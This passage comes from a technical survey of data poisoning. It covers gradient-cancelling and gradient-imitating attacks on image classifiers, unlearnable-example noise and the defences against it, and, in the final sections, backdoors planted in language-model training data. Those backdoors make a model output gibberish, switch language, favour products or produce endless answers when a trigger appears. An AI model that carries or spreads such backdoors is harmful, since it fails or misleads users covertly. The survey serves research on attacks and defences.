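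The poison in the second case, however, needs m = 1.28 under a model that gives the clean examples only −0.1, so it has to lie almost thirteen times as far from the decision boundary as they do. Pixels have a fixed range, so such images may not exist. Lu and colleagues prove that exceeding the minimum is also sufficient for a two-class linear model, but only if the attacker can use any input. They confirmed this on an artificial dataset with two features, where gradient cancelling reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the poison reached the calculated minimum.

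For neural networks, exceeding the minimum amount of poison does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. The formula for the minimum covers only the last layer, but the poison must also cancel the gradients of all the other layers. Even where the whole gradient is zero, training a newly initialised network may lead to a different solution.

### What gradient cancelling did to networks

Lu and colleagues obtained targets with an existing method that corrupts a trained model's parameters directly. They then computed the poison, added it to the clean data, and trained a new model from scratch. The table shows the accuracy each victim lost, in percentage points, and the amount of poison as a share of the clean set. TinyImageNet contains 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

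| Data and victim | Clean accuracy (%) | 2022 attack, 3% poison | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 2.79 | about 23 | 63.83 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 |

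At 3% poison, gradient cancelling did two to nine times as much damage as total gradient descent ascent. Networks had therefore looked more robust than they were, largely because earlier attacks had not found the most damaging poison.

The MNIST results in the table come from attacks that could use pixel values outside the range of the real images, which an image file could not contain. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 11.28 points, the three-layer network by 3.25 and the convolutional network by 5.87. These figures better represent an attacker who has to submit actual images. The clipped attack still did about five times as much damage to the convolutional network as the 2022 attack. The results for photographs also appear to come from unclipped poison, so they may overstate the threat.

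The minimum fraction is a poor guide to how much damage a small amount of poison does, because it is the amount needed to reproduce the target model exactly. For the MNIST convolutional network, Lu and colleagues give a minimum of 98% of the clean set, but 10% lowered accuracy by 20.10 points, most of the 24.78-point gap between the clean model and the target. The 98% figure comes from the formula for two classes, which they found more informative in practice. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

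Sever reduced the damage from the clipped poison at 3% from 5.87 points to 4.36. Deep partition aggregation, which splits the training data among many models and has them vote, reduced the three-layer network's accuracy loss from 2.25 points to 1.29 when it used 1,200 models and the poison equalled 0.8% of the clean set. But even without poison, voting lowered the network's accuracy from 98.04% to 94.65%, a larger drop than the attack caused on the undefended network.

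### Images that imitate a malicious gradient

The attacks described so far insert a fixed set of poisoned examples before training begins. In distributed training, where many participants compute gradients and a server averages them, a malicious participant has more power because it can send any list of numbers in place of a real gradient and change that list at every step. By 2017, researchers had shown that a single such participant can ruin a model.

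Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether an attacker who may submit only data could do the same. They gave this attacker the same opportunities as one who sends gradients. The attacker sees the network's current weights and adds new images to every training batch. The batch's clean images stay hidden, but the attacker has a separate sample of the same kind of data. At each training step, the attacker does the following:

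1. Compute the gradients of the sample images at the current weights.
2. Use them to work out a malicious gradient.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poison images until their average gradient resembles the malicious one.
4. Add the images to the batch, and start again after the victim has updated the weights.

The third step borrows from privacy attacks called gradient inversion, which reconstruct a person's training images from the gradient that their device sent. A privacy attack always has a solution because real images produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image. In the one-number model, a point c has the gradient w − c, so at w = 2 an attacker can imitate a gradient of −8 with c = 10 but cannot imitate −20. Imitation is even harder with networks because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, while the network in the experiments has 1.6 million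 parameters.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried to imitate three malicious gradients:

- Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient of the batch, so the victim's update raises the loss. If 1% of the batch is poison, the poison's average gradient must be more than 99 times as large as the clean one.
- The orthogonal gradient turns the average at a right angle to the clean gradient, so training makes no progress.
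- "Little is enough" starts from the clean average and shifts every entry by a multiple of its usual variation. Its inventors designed it to get past servers that discard unusual gradients.

### Damage under step-by-step poisoning

The victim was a convolutional network that reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Attackers who sent gradients directly and controlled 1% of each batch reduced its accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing. This worked with all three gradients, whether the network was trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent or with Adam, a variant that rescales the gradients.

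Data poisoning was less reliable. With ordinary gradient descent and 1% poison in each batch, images that imitated the "little is enough" gradient caused training to break down in three of four runs. All the images had valid pixel values. The other two kinds of poison at most slowed training slightly. "Little is enough" may have worked best because its objective favors very large gradients, and a larger shift always moves a plain average further.

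None of the poison made the convolutional network useless when it was trained with Adam. When images that imitated gradient ascent made up 20% of each batch, the network's best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 61.2%, and it took 34 passes over the data to reach its best instead of four. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling prevents one huge gradient from throwing the weights far off course. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, failed under Adam when the poison imitated gradient ascent or the orthogonal gradient, but only with much more poison.

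The attack did the most damage when pixel values were unrestricted, less when the values had to be valid, and the least when every poison image had to stay very close to a real one. Keeping the best version of the network from earlier in training, a common precaution, also reduced the harm.

The attacker also supplies more poison images than the 1% share suggests. In ordinary poisoning, the victim trains on the same poison images in every pass. Here the attacker computes new ones for each batch, based on the model's current weights. Over a full run of up to 50 passes, the attacker would supply about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. Someone who can only leave pictures on a website for a crawler to collect cannot do this.

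### The claim to be first

Bouaziz and colleagues present their attack as the first availability attack on neural networks by data poisoning. They also make a narrower claim, that it is the first to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing when only a minority of the data is poisoned.

The broad form of the claim is wrong if an availability attack is poisoning that raises the error on ordinary inputs, because pGAN and total gradient descent ascent had already done this, though the damage was modest. Bouaziz and colleagues know of both and argue that a slight loss of accuracy does not make a model unusable, which is reasonable for the 2022 results. But they do not cite gradient cancelling, which had already reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 81% with 3% poison in a fixed training set. A classifier with 81% accuracy may still be usable, depending on the task.

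Yang and colleagues' 2017 autoencoder attack brought accuracy closer to chance, reducing it to about 17% on MNIST, but they updated the victim model only on poisoned data. Unlearnable examples can reduce accuracy to nearly the same level, but they require changes to most or all of the training images.

The narrow claim therefore seems to hold against the earlier attacks described here. It applies to an attacker who follows the training run step by step, and the strongest result comes from four runs of one small network with one training method. Bouaziz and colleagues name two open problems: attackers who are limited in how often they can make new poison, and attackers who have no access to the weights.

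### How much damage a few per cent can do

For a fixed training set, the best evidence comes from two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. Gradient cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 14 points with 3% poison, and the 2025 attack by Engstrom and colleagues lowered a standard network's accuracy by about ten points with 2.5%.

The two CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile because Engstrom and colleagues report that the best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one point under their conditions. Either they did not count gradient cancelling among the earlier attacks, or it did far worse in their tests than in the 2023 paper. The limit on pixel values could explain part of such a gap but probably not all of it, since clipping reduced the damage on MNIST by two fifths to a half. Until another group repeats the 2023 experiments on photographs, ten points is a safer estimate than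 fourteen for how much accuracy a CIFAR-10 network can lose when about 3% of its training data is poisoned.

That more than doubles the number of errors but does not make the network useless. The attacker must also know the training data and the network. The victim may use a different architecture, training method or random initialisation, and He and colleagues identify this uncertainty as a main reason why poison for deep networks loses its effect. They address it by computing poison that also works on slightly altered versions of the trained model. For untargeted attacks, however, they change most or all of the training set because they consider attacks that poison only a small share too hard.

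Integrity attacks are much more effective and need less poisoned data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by amounts too small to see. Across 900 combinations of a test image and a wrong class, the network gave the chosen wrong answer 79% of the time on average. The paper's main point is that many targets are much harder than this average suggests. In about one combination in six, the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. One measure they use to predict which targets are difficult is the minimum poisoning fraction from 2023. They calculate it for a clean model after a single gradient step that moves its parameters just far enough to give the chosen wrong answer.

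There is little evidence on availability attacks that poison less than 1% of the data. With poisoned data equal to 0.8% of the clean set, gradient cancelling without clipping lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. That 0.8% is still 80 times the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could have controlled for $60 a year in 2023.

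## Perturbing every training image: unlearnable examples

The attacks in the previous section poisoned only a few per cent of a fixed training set but could change those images a great deal. Other attacks slightly alter all or most of the training images and keep the true labels. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples because a network trained on them does badly on unaltered images.

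An outsider can rarely alter an entire training set, so the attacker in this setting is usually the owner of the data. For example, a social media company could alter every photo before displaying it. People could still enjoy the photos, but a developer who scraped them without permission and trained on them would get a useless model.

Let x be the images, y their labels and δ the changes to the images. The bilevel problem is the same as before, except that the victim trains on x + δ with the labels y, and no pixel value may change by more than a limit ε.

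On CIFAR-10, the limit ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of image files. Random noise of that size does little harm. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.56% to 90.52%. The owner therefore has to compute the noise, and researchers have found several ways to do so.

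### An autoencoder trained against a simulated learner

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator g that takes a clean image and outputs the noise to add to it. The generator resembles an autoencoder, and its last layer cannot produce values above ε. The owner adjusts the generator's weights ξ:

choose ξ to maximise: loss of ŵ on clean images

where ŵ minimises: training loss on x + g(x) with the labels y

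This generator alters a whole dataset and learns from a gradient, whereas the 2017 autoencoder method produced one poison image at a time, guided by a single reward.

A simulated classifier takes the place of the victim's model. When the two networks simply took turns, neither settled down, so Feng and colleagues separated their training:

1. Give the classifier new random weights and train it on the altered images, recording its weights and the batch of images at every step.
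2. Return to each recorded step and compute the classifier's next update on images with the current noise.
3. Measure the updated classifier's loss on the clean versions of those images, and move the generator's weights in the direction that raises it.
4. Start again with a new classifier, for 500 rounds in total.

Step 3 differentiates through one training step, so this is back-gradient optimisation with T = 1, repeated along the classifier's whole training path.

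On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced the accuracy of a five-layer convolutional network from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, where the noise could be much larger (up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. This is far below chance, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. An error-specific version of the noise was designed to make the network mistake each digit for the next one up, and the network did so 79.7% of the time.

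The method is slow, taking five to seven days to produce the noise for CIFAR-10, according to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021).

### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did not try to raise the loss on clean data at all. Their noise and their model both serve the same objective:

minimise over w and δ: training loss on x + δ with the labels y

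The owner trains a model for a number of steps, then adjusts the noise on all the images to lower the model's loss further, and repeats. The adjustment uses projected gradient descent, which moves each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and cuts the total change back to ε if it exceeds that limit. Because the noise and the model are both adjusted to lower the same loss, the owner never has to differentiate through the training.

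This noise makes training easier, but Huang and colleagues report that it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.77% to 19.93%. They argue that an example with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the model has nothing to learn from it.

The noise can be different for every image or one fixed pattern for each class. Fixed patterns are more practical for private individuals, who could add a ready-made pattern computed from public data to their own pictures. Huang and colleagues planned an app for this purpose.

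### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues did the reverse and raised the loss:

choose δ to maximise: loss of a fixed model w* on x + δ with the labels y

The owner first trains w* on clean images, then keeps it fixed. This is the standard way to make adversarial examples, but here the owner publishes them as training data with their true labels.

In a class-targeted version, the owner pairs each class with another and adds noise that lowers the fixed model's loss for the paired class's label. A picture of a dog might receive noise that makes the fixed model classify it as a cat, while its published label remains "dog".

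On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, or to 7.25% with the class-targeted version. The noise also worked on four other types of network, and the data owner did not need to know in advance which type would be trained. Halving the noise limit to 4/255 weakened the attack, leaving accuracies of 40.14% and 23.79%.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the class-targeted version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the plain version reduced it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the plain version pushes most images towards a small number of wrong classes, so the added features carry little information about the label and the network ignores them.

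Error-maximising noise also suits a company that continually receives new photos, because the company can process each image separately, whereas error-minimising noise requires the whole training set at once.

### Neural tangent generalization attacks

Yuan and Wu return to the original bilevel problem but replace the victim's training with a formula. A network with extremely wide layers behaves predictably during training, and in the limit of infinite width, a formula gives its average prediction, over all random starting weights, after t training steps. This formula depends on the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′), which is a sum over all the network's parameters. Each parameter contributes the product of the rates at which it changes the network's output for image x and for image x′. A high value means that training on one image strongly affects the prediction for the other.

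predictions on V = K′ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of altered training images, and K′ contains those between validation images and training images. Y holds the training labels as numbers, I is the identity matrix, and η is the step size.

If the training set is a single image with label 1 and a kernel value of 1 with itself, the bracket equals 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63, at ηt = 1. For a validation image of the same class whose kernel value with the training image is 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.51. If noise on the training image lowers their kernel value to 0.3, the prediction falls to about 0.19. The owner can differentiate the formula with respect to the pixels and follow the gradient without training a network.

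Inverting K for the whole dataset would take too much computation, so Yuan and Wu divide the images into blocks and solve the problem for each block. The noise on an image can then depend only on the images in its block, which weakens the attack when blocks are small. In one set of tests, a ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy with blocks of one image, 80.34% with blocks of 100, and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. At the largest of these sizes, the computation for CIFAR-10 took about five hours.

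The choice of t also matters, because developers usually stop training early, before noise that only works late in training can take effect. The best result used t = 8 and cut accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%, while an infinite t left it at 81.45%. The t = 8 result was the best of twelve combinations of t and the type of wide network, and an owner who does not know the victim's model could not be sure of choosing the right combination.

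The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from the four original papers:

| Noise | Network | Accuracy with clean training data (%) | Accuracy with altered training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Five-layer convolutional | 77.28 | 28.77 |
| Error-minimising | ResNet-18 | 94.77 | 19.93 |
| Error-maximising | ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 6.25 |
| Neural tangent | ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 33.29 |

The networks and training procedures differ, but Fowl and colleagues found the same ranking when they tested three of the methods on a ResNet-18. The autoencoder gave 31.10%, error-minimising noise 19.85% and their own method 6.25%.

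### Why lowering and raising the loss both work

Noise can ruin a model either by lowering the loss or by raising it, because the two objectives concern different models. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss of a model that trains together with the noise, while error-maximising noise raises the loss of an already trained model that the victim never uses. The victim trains a new model from random weights, and it can fit both kinds of altered image. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the error-maximising images.

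A network trained on images with error-minimising noise can learn to predict the label from the noise. Clean test images contain no such noise, so the network has little basis for classifying them. Huang and colleagues' explanation that there is nothing to learn seems incomplete, because a new network with random weights starts with a high loss on the perturbed images and has to learn something to reduce it.

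Error-maximising noise adds faint features to a dog picture that the fixed model associates with cats. The victim's network learns to associate these features with dogs, so it classifies a clean picture of a cat containing the same features as a dog.

Fowl and colleagues have good evidence for this explanation. In the class-targeted version, the victim's network confused the pairs of classes that the owner had chosen. Relabelling each altered image with the class that the fixed model assigned to it, so that the dog with cat features became a "cat", raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The altered images therefore contain useful information about the wrong classes. A developer cannot use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the owner's fixed model.

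This also explains why error-maximising noise can reduce accuracy below chance. A network that has only learned to recognise noise should do no worse than chance on clean images, but one that has learned to label cats as dogs will be wrong most of the time.

### The shortcut account

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022), Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that all four methods work by creating shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the picture shows. They trained simple classifiers to predict each image's label from the noise alone. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that a linear model got more than 90% of the labels right for every method, and a two-layer network got nearly all of them right. The noise is therefore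 almost linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum of pixel values per class is almost enough to identify the class.

Feng and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019. The classifier predicted the correct class 72.98% of the time when given only the noise that their generator produced for CIFAR-10 test images.

Noise this faint can outweigh the picture itself in a linear model's score. Suppose all the images in a class carry the same random pattern, which raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. A linear model can use a weight of +1 wherever the pattern raises a value and −1 wherever it lowers one. The pattern then adds 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the score. The picture's own values lie between 0 and 1 and largely cancel out because the signs of the weights are random, so they typically contribute 55 or less. Another class's random pattern would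 contribute only about 2.

Yu and colleagues also made linearly separable noise without a network, and it did more damage than most existing methods. Linear separability therefore seems to be enough for an attack to succeed.

Noise can lower accuracy even when a linear model cannot separate it by class. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe an example from 2022, autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's change depends on the changes to its neighbours.

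The account also does not explain which mistakes a network will make on clean images, or why its accuracy can fall below chance. The most separable noise is not always the most harmful. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to whole images, noise included, and measured its accuracy on the training labels. Accuracy was 48.04% for clean CIFAR-10 images, 99.98% with error-minimising noise and 99.79% with neural tangent noise. It was only 76.12% with error-maximising noise, the most harmful of the methods in the tests by Fowl and colleagues.

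Developers can use this test in practice because it doesn't require the clean images. If a simple linear model fits CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, that is a sign that someone has altered the data. The test would miss autoregressive noise, for which the figure was 48.75%, about the same as for clean images.

### When some of the images are clean

These results assume that the owner alters every training image. A developer may also have older copies from before the owner started adding noise, or pictures from other sources. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of clean CIFAR-10 images and images with error-maximising noise, and compared them with networks that trained on the clean part alone:

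| Clean share of the training set (%) | Accuracy with the clean images only (%) | Accuracy with clean and altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.30 | 85.34 |
| 20 | 87.90 | 88.23 |
| 50 | 92.48 | 92.20 |
| 80 | 93.90 | 93.65 |

Fowl and colleagues consider this a success because the altered images are nearly worthless to the developer, but it fails to make the model useless. With noise on 90% of the images, the network still reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with about 6% when every image carried noise. Gradient cancelling, which can change individual images much more, did more damage with a poison set only 3% the size of the clean set.

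The shortcut account may explain why a few clean images help so much. They contain no noise, so the network can fit them only by learning what the pictures show. Yuan and Wu also found that partial poisoning has a limited effect, but they argue that partial poisoning may be good enough for the owner if developers discard the altered data.

Face recognition is a partial exception. In tests on WebFace, a collection of face images, Huang and colleagues, and later Fowl and colleagues, altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect. The network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 16% with error-minimising noise and to 8% with class-targeted noise. The noise probably worked here because each person is a separate class. If all of a person's training pictures carry noise, the network never has to learn that person's face, however many clean pictures of other people it trains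 on.

If this explanation is right, unaltered photos that friends or employers post online could undo much of the protection. This use is also closer to an integrity attack, since the system can still recognise everyone else.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence, adversarial training, was originally meant for attacks on finished models. For every training image, the developer searches for the small change that raises the network's current loss the most, and trains on the changed image:

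minimise over w: highest loss of any image within a distance ρ of x + δ

The noise changes each pixel by at most ε, so the clean image lies within ε of the altered one. If ρ is at least ε and the network correctly classifies every image within ρ of the altered one, it also classifies the clean image correctly. In practice, a smaller ρ can be enough.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older convolutional network, and a ρ of 4/255, half the usual limit on the noise. Adversarial training on clean data typically gives an accuracy of around 85%. For altered data, they measured:

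| Noise | Accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 84.91 |
| Error-minimising | 72.41 |
| Error-maximising | 85.11 |
| Neural tangent | 83.41 |
| Autoregressive | 79.94 |
| Robust error-minimising | 51.09 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 12.20 |

Three of the four original methods lose almost all their effect, and error-minimising noise loses most of it. The newer methods in the last two rows retain more of theirs.

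*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) traces the weakness of error-minimising noise to its objective. The noise makes the loss low on the altered image itself, but the loss rises again as soon as adversarial training changes the image slightly, so the network still has something to learn. The robust version therefore minimises the loss that adversarial training uses:

minimise over w and δ: highest loss of any image within a distance ρ of x + δ

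One-Pixel Shortcut, also from 2022, changes one pixel for each class. It probably withstands adversarial training because a single pixel can change by far more than ρ, leaving the clean image outside the region that the training covers.

Even when adversarial training works as a defense, it lowers accuracy and takes much more computation. Fowl and colleagues used it on images with class-targeted noise and recovered an accuracy of 83.01%, more than 11 percentage points below that of ordinary training on clean images. The loss is larger on harder tasks. They cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet falls from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training.

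### Removing the noise

Developers routinely make their training data more varied by altering images at random, which is called augmentation. Common augmentations did little against class-targeted noise in Fowl and colleagues' tests. Blending pairs of images and their labels raised accuracy to 15.86%, blurring to 11.94%, and cutting out patches to 8.11%.

Some equally simple changes work much better. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong, found in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* that JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale defeats many kinds of noise. This makes sense if the network depends on faint patterns, because JPEG compression discards fine detail and greyscale conversion discards differences in colour. People and, apparently, networks can still recognise the object afterwards.

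Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) exploited the separability of the noise by estimating the linearly separable part of the altered images and removing it. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images with neural tangent noise from 40.78% to 82.21%. Another method from 2023, AVATAR, adds random noise to the altered images, then uses a diffusion model to remove both that noise and the owner's. It requires a diffusion model already trained on suitable images.

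A developer can also train a network without labels by using contrastive learning. The network learns to recognise which pictures are altered versions of the same original, and the developer adds a classifier afterwards. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that this method learns useful features from images with error-minimising noise and reaches high accuracy. The noise mainly provides a shortcut to the label, which does not help a network trained without labels.

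Starting from a pretrained network also changes which methods do the most harm. Error-maximising noise was the most harmful method for networks trained from scratch, but when Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on altered images, it was the least harmful of the eight methods they tested, leaving accuracy at 76.56%. Error-minimising noise reduced accuracy to 30.76%. They caution that such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and the network.

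Newer kinds of noise target particular defences. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe two methods from 2025 but tested neither. ARMOR accounts for likely augmentations when computing the noise. Enhanced Unlearnable Examples combines filters with changes to single pixels, and holds up better under adversarial training than neural tangent noise.

### "A false sense of security"

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made a more fundamental objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They studied tools that alter personal photos to defeat face recognition, and concluded that such tools give users "a false sense of security". A user alters a photo once, before publishing it, and the alteration has to work against every future model. A developer who has scraped the photo can keep it until a better defence against the alteration is available, and the user can't replace that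 copy with a better-protected version.

Error-minimising noise illustrates the problem. Huang and colleagues presented it in January 2021, and by March 2022 *Robust Unlearnable Examples* had shown that adversarial training could break it. That paper's improved noise protects only pictures released afterwards. Anyone who had already scraped a picture with the 2021 noise could now train a model on it adversarially.

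One reply is that the noise can be useful even if developers can defeat it. Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and Yuan and Wu hope that developers will discard the altered images. A company with plenty of other data might not bother to clean them. This reply was stronger in 2021, when adversarial training was the main defence that worked. Developers can now convert images to greyscale or compress them, which takes very little computation, and they need only a small set of clean test images to check whether it has helped.

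Data owners can also respond by designing stronger noise, but they have to anticipate every defence, while a developer can try one after another. Of the eight methods that Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested, One-Pixel Shortcut withstood adversarial training best, but logistic regression fitted the images perfectly, so the noise would be easy to detect. Logistic regression did not detect autoregressive noise, but adversarial training brought accuracy back to almost 80%. None of the eight both avoided detection and withstood adversarial training.

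## Language models poisoned to output gibberish

Unlearnable examples work only if nearly every training image carries the noise, but attacks on language models can succeed with a far smaller share of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models of very different sizes output gibberish by adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data. For the largest model, these made up 0.00016% of the training text. They call this denial of service, the usual term for stopping people from using a computer service. The models output gibberish only after a trigger phrase and otherwise work normally, so the result doesn't mean that 250 documents can ruin a language model in general.

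### 250 documents among billions of tokens

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it trains on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

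For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They created the poisoned documents without any optimisation. Each began like an ordinary document and continued with the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The measure of gibberish was perplexity:

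perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, which was enough to make the text visibly worse.

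The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 documents raised the perplexity of the smallest model's output by about 240, and that of the other three by roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model was affected least even though the poison made up 0.0035% of its training tokens, about 22 times the share for the largest model. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

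In this comparison, the bigger models also had more data. If bigger models learn from fewer examples, that could have hidden a real dilution effect. But in extra runs with the two smaller models, perplexity began to climb after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double. These runs cover only a fourfold range of data. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range with fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

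They also fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results and found that the number of poisoned examples needed grows approximately as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, this rises only from 1.93 to 2.44 as n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They caution that many other formulas would fit the results over this range. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish or switching languages.

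### A backdoor that makes the model useless

This attack is a backdoor because the behaviour depends on a trigger. It could also be an availability attack, since "backdoor" describes when a model fails, not what its users lose. With most backdoors, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, which makes them integrity attacks. Here the attacker has no preferred answer, and the trigger makes the output useless whatever the question, so the user effectively loses access to the model.

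*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the division into targeted and untargeted attacks comes from classifiers and doesn't cover everything that can go wrong when a model writes text. The gibberish attack fits neither category well because it targets chosen inputs without aiming for a specific wrong output.

The attack's narrow scope counts against calling it an availability attack. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the model's error on ordinary inputs stays the same, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes affected every victim's daily mail. The scope could grow, however, because someone other than the user can place the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that website owners could put such a phrase on their pages to stop language models from using the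 content. If a model retrieved one of these pages to answer an ordinary question, the user would then get gibberish.

An attacker who spread the phrase over many popular pages could perhaps disrupt the service for many people, though neither group tested this. The operator could easily fix the problem by deleting the phrase from everything the model receives. There is no such simple fix for a model that has become worse in general.

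The attack is much harder to detect beforehand than ordinary availability poisoning. In the 2025 experiments, the perplexity of output without the trigger stayed low throughout training, so a developer who tested the model on clean prompts would have noticed nothing. Souly and colleagues ran standard benchmarks only on models with other backdoors, so this low perplexity is the only evidence that models with the gibberish backdoor otherwise performed normally. In a pretrained model with the language-switching backdoor, none of eight benchmark scores changed by more than one percentage point.

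Once somebody uses the trigger, however, the failure is obvious, because gibberish is easier to recognize than a believable false answer. An operator can then look for what the failed prompts have in common.

The attack is therefore best described as a backdoor that causes a loss of availability for triggered inputs. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of an availability attack, which requires poisoning to raise the error on ordinary inputs. Its poisoning fraction can't be compared with those of the attacks on spam filters and image classifiers that meet this definition.

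### Denial of service that survives fine-tuning, and answers that don't end

Zhang and colleagues had introduced the gibberish attack a year earlier, as one of four goals an attacker might have in poisoning pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first to imitate good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Some of the poisoned models still produced gibberish in response to every prompt containing the trigger. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models did.

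The attack also worked when Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training tokens, or a million tokens, but it did not clearly work with 100,000. This agrees well with the later results of Souly and colleagues, who found that 100 poisoned documents (168,000 tokens, at an average of 1,680 per document) were too few and 250 (420,000 tokens) were enough. The two studies used different kinds of document and different tests for gibberish, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

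It isn't clear whether a backdoor planted with only 250 documents would survive the same treatment. Souly and colleagues tested this for the language-switching backdoor, and fine-tuning a poisoned model to answer in English removed the backdoor almost completely. They did not run this test on the gibberish backdoor.

One of the four attacks in the 2024 study had no trigger. It made models favour one product over another, or repeat a false claim, whenever a user asked for a particular comparison. This affects every user who asks, but it is an integrity attack because the attacker chooses the errors and the model's other outputs don't get worse.

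*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses "denial of service" in another sense, for an attack that makes a model's answers extremely long. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take more computing time and leave a server with less capacity for other users. In the paper's tests, one poisoned example in a fine-tuning set of ten made GPT-4o continue to its limit of 16,384 tokens on certain requests, up from about 500. The quality of its answers on two sets of normal prompts did not change. In other versions of the attack, a hidden trigger sets off the long output, or an AI agent gets stuck repeating the same action.

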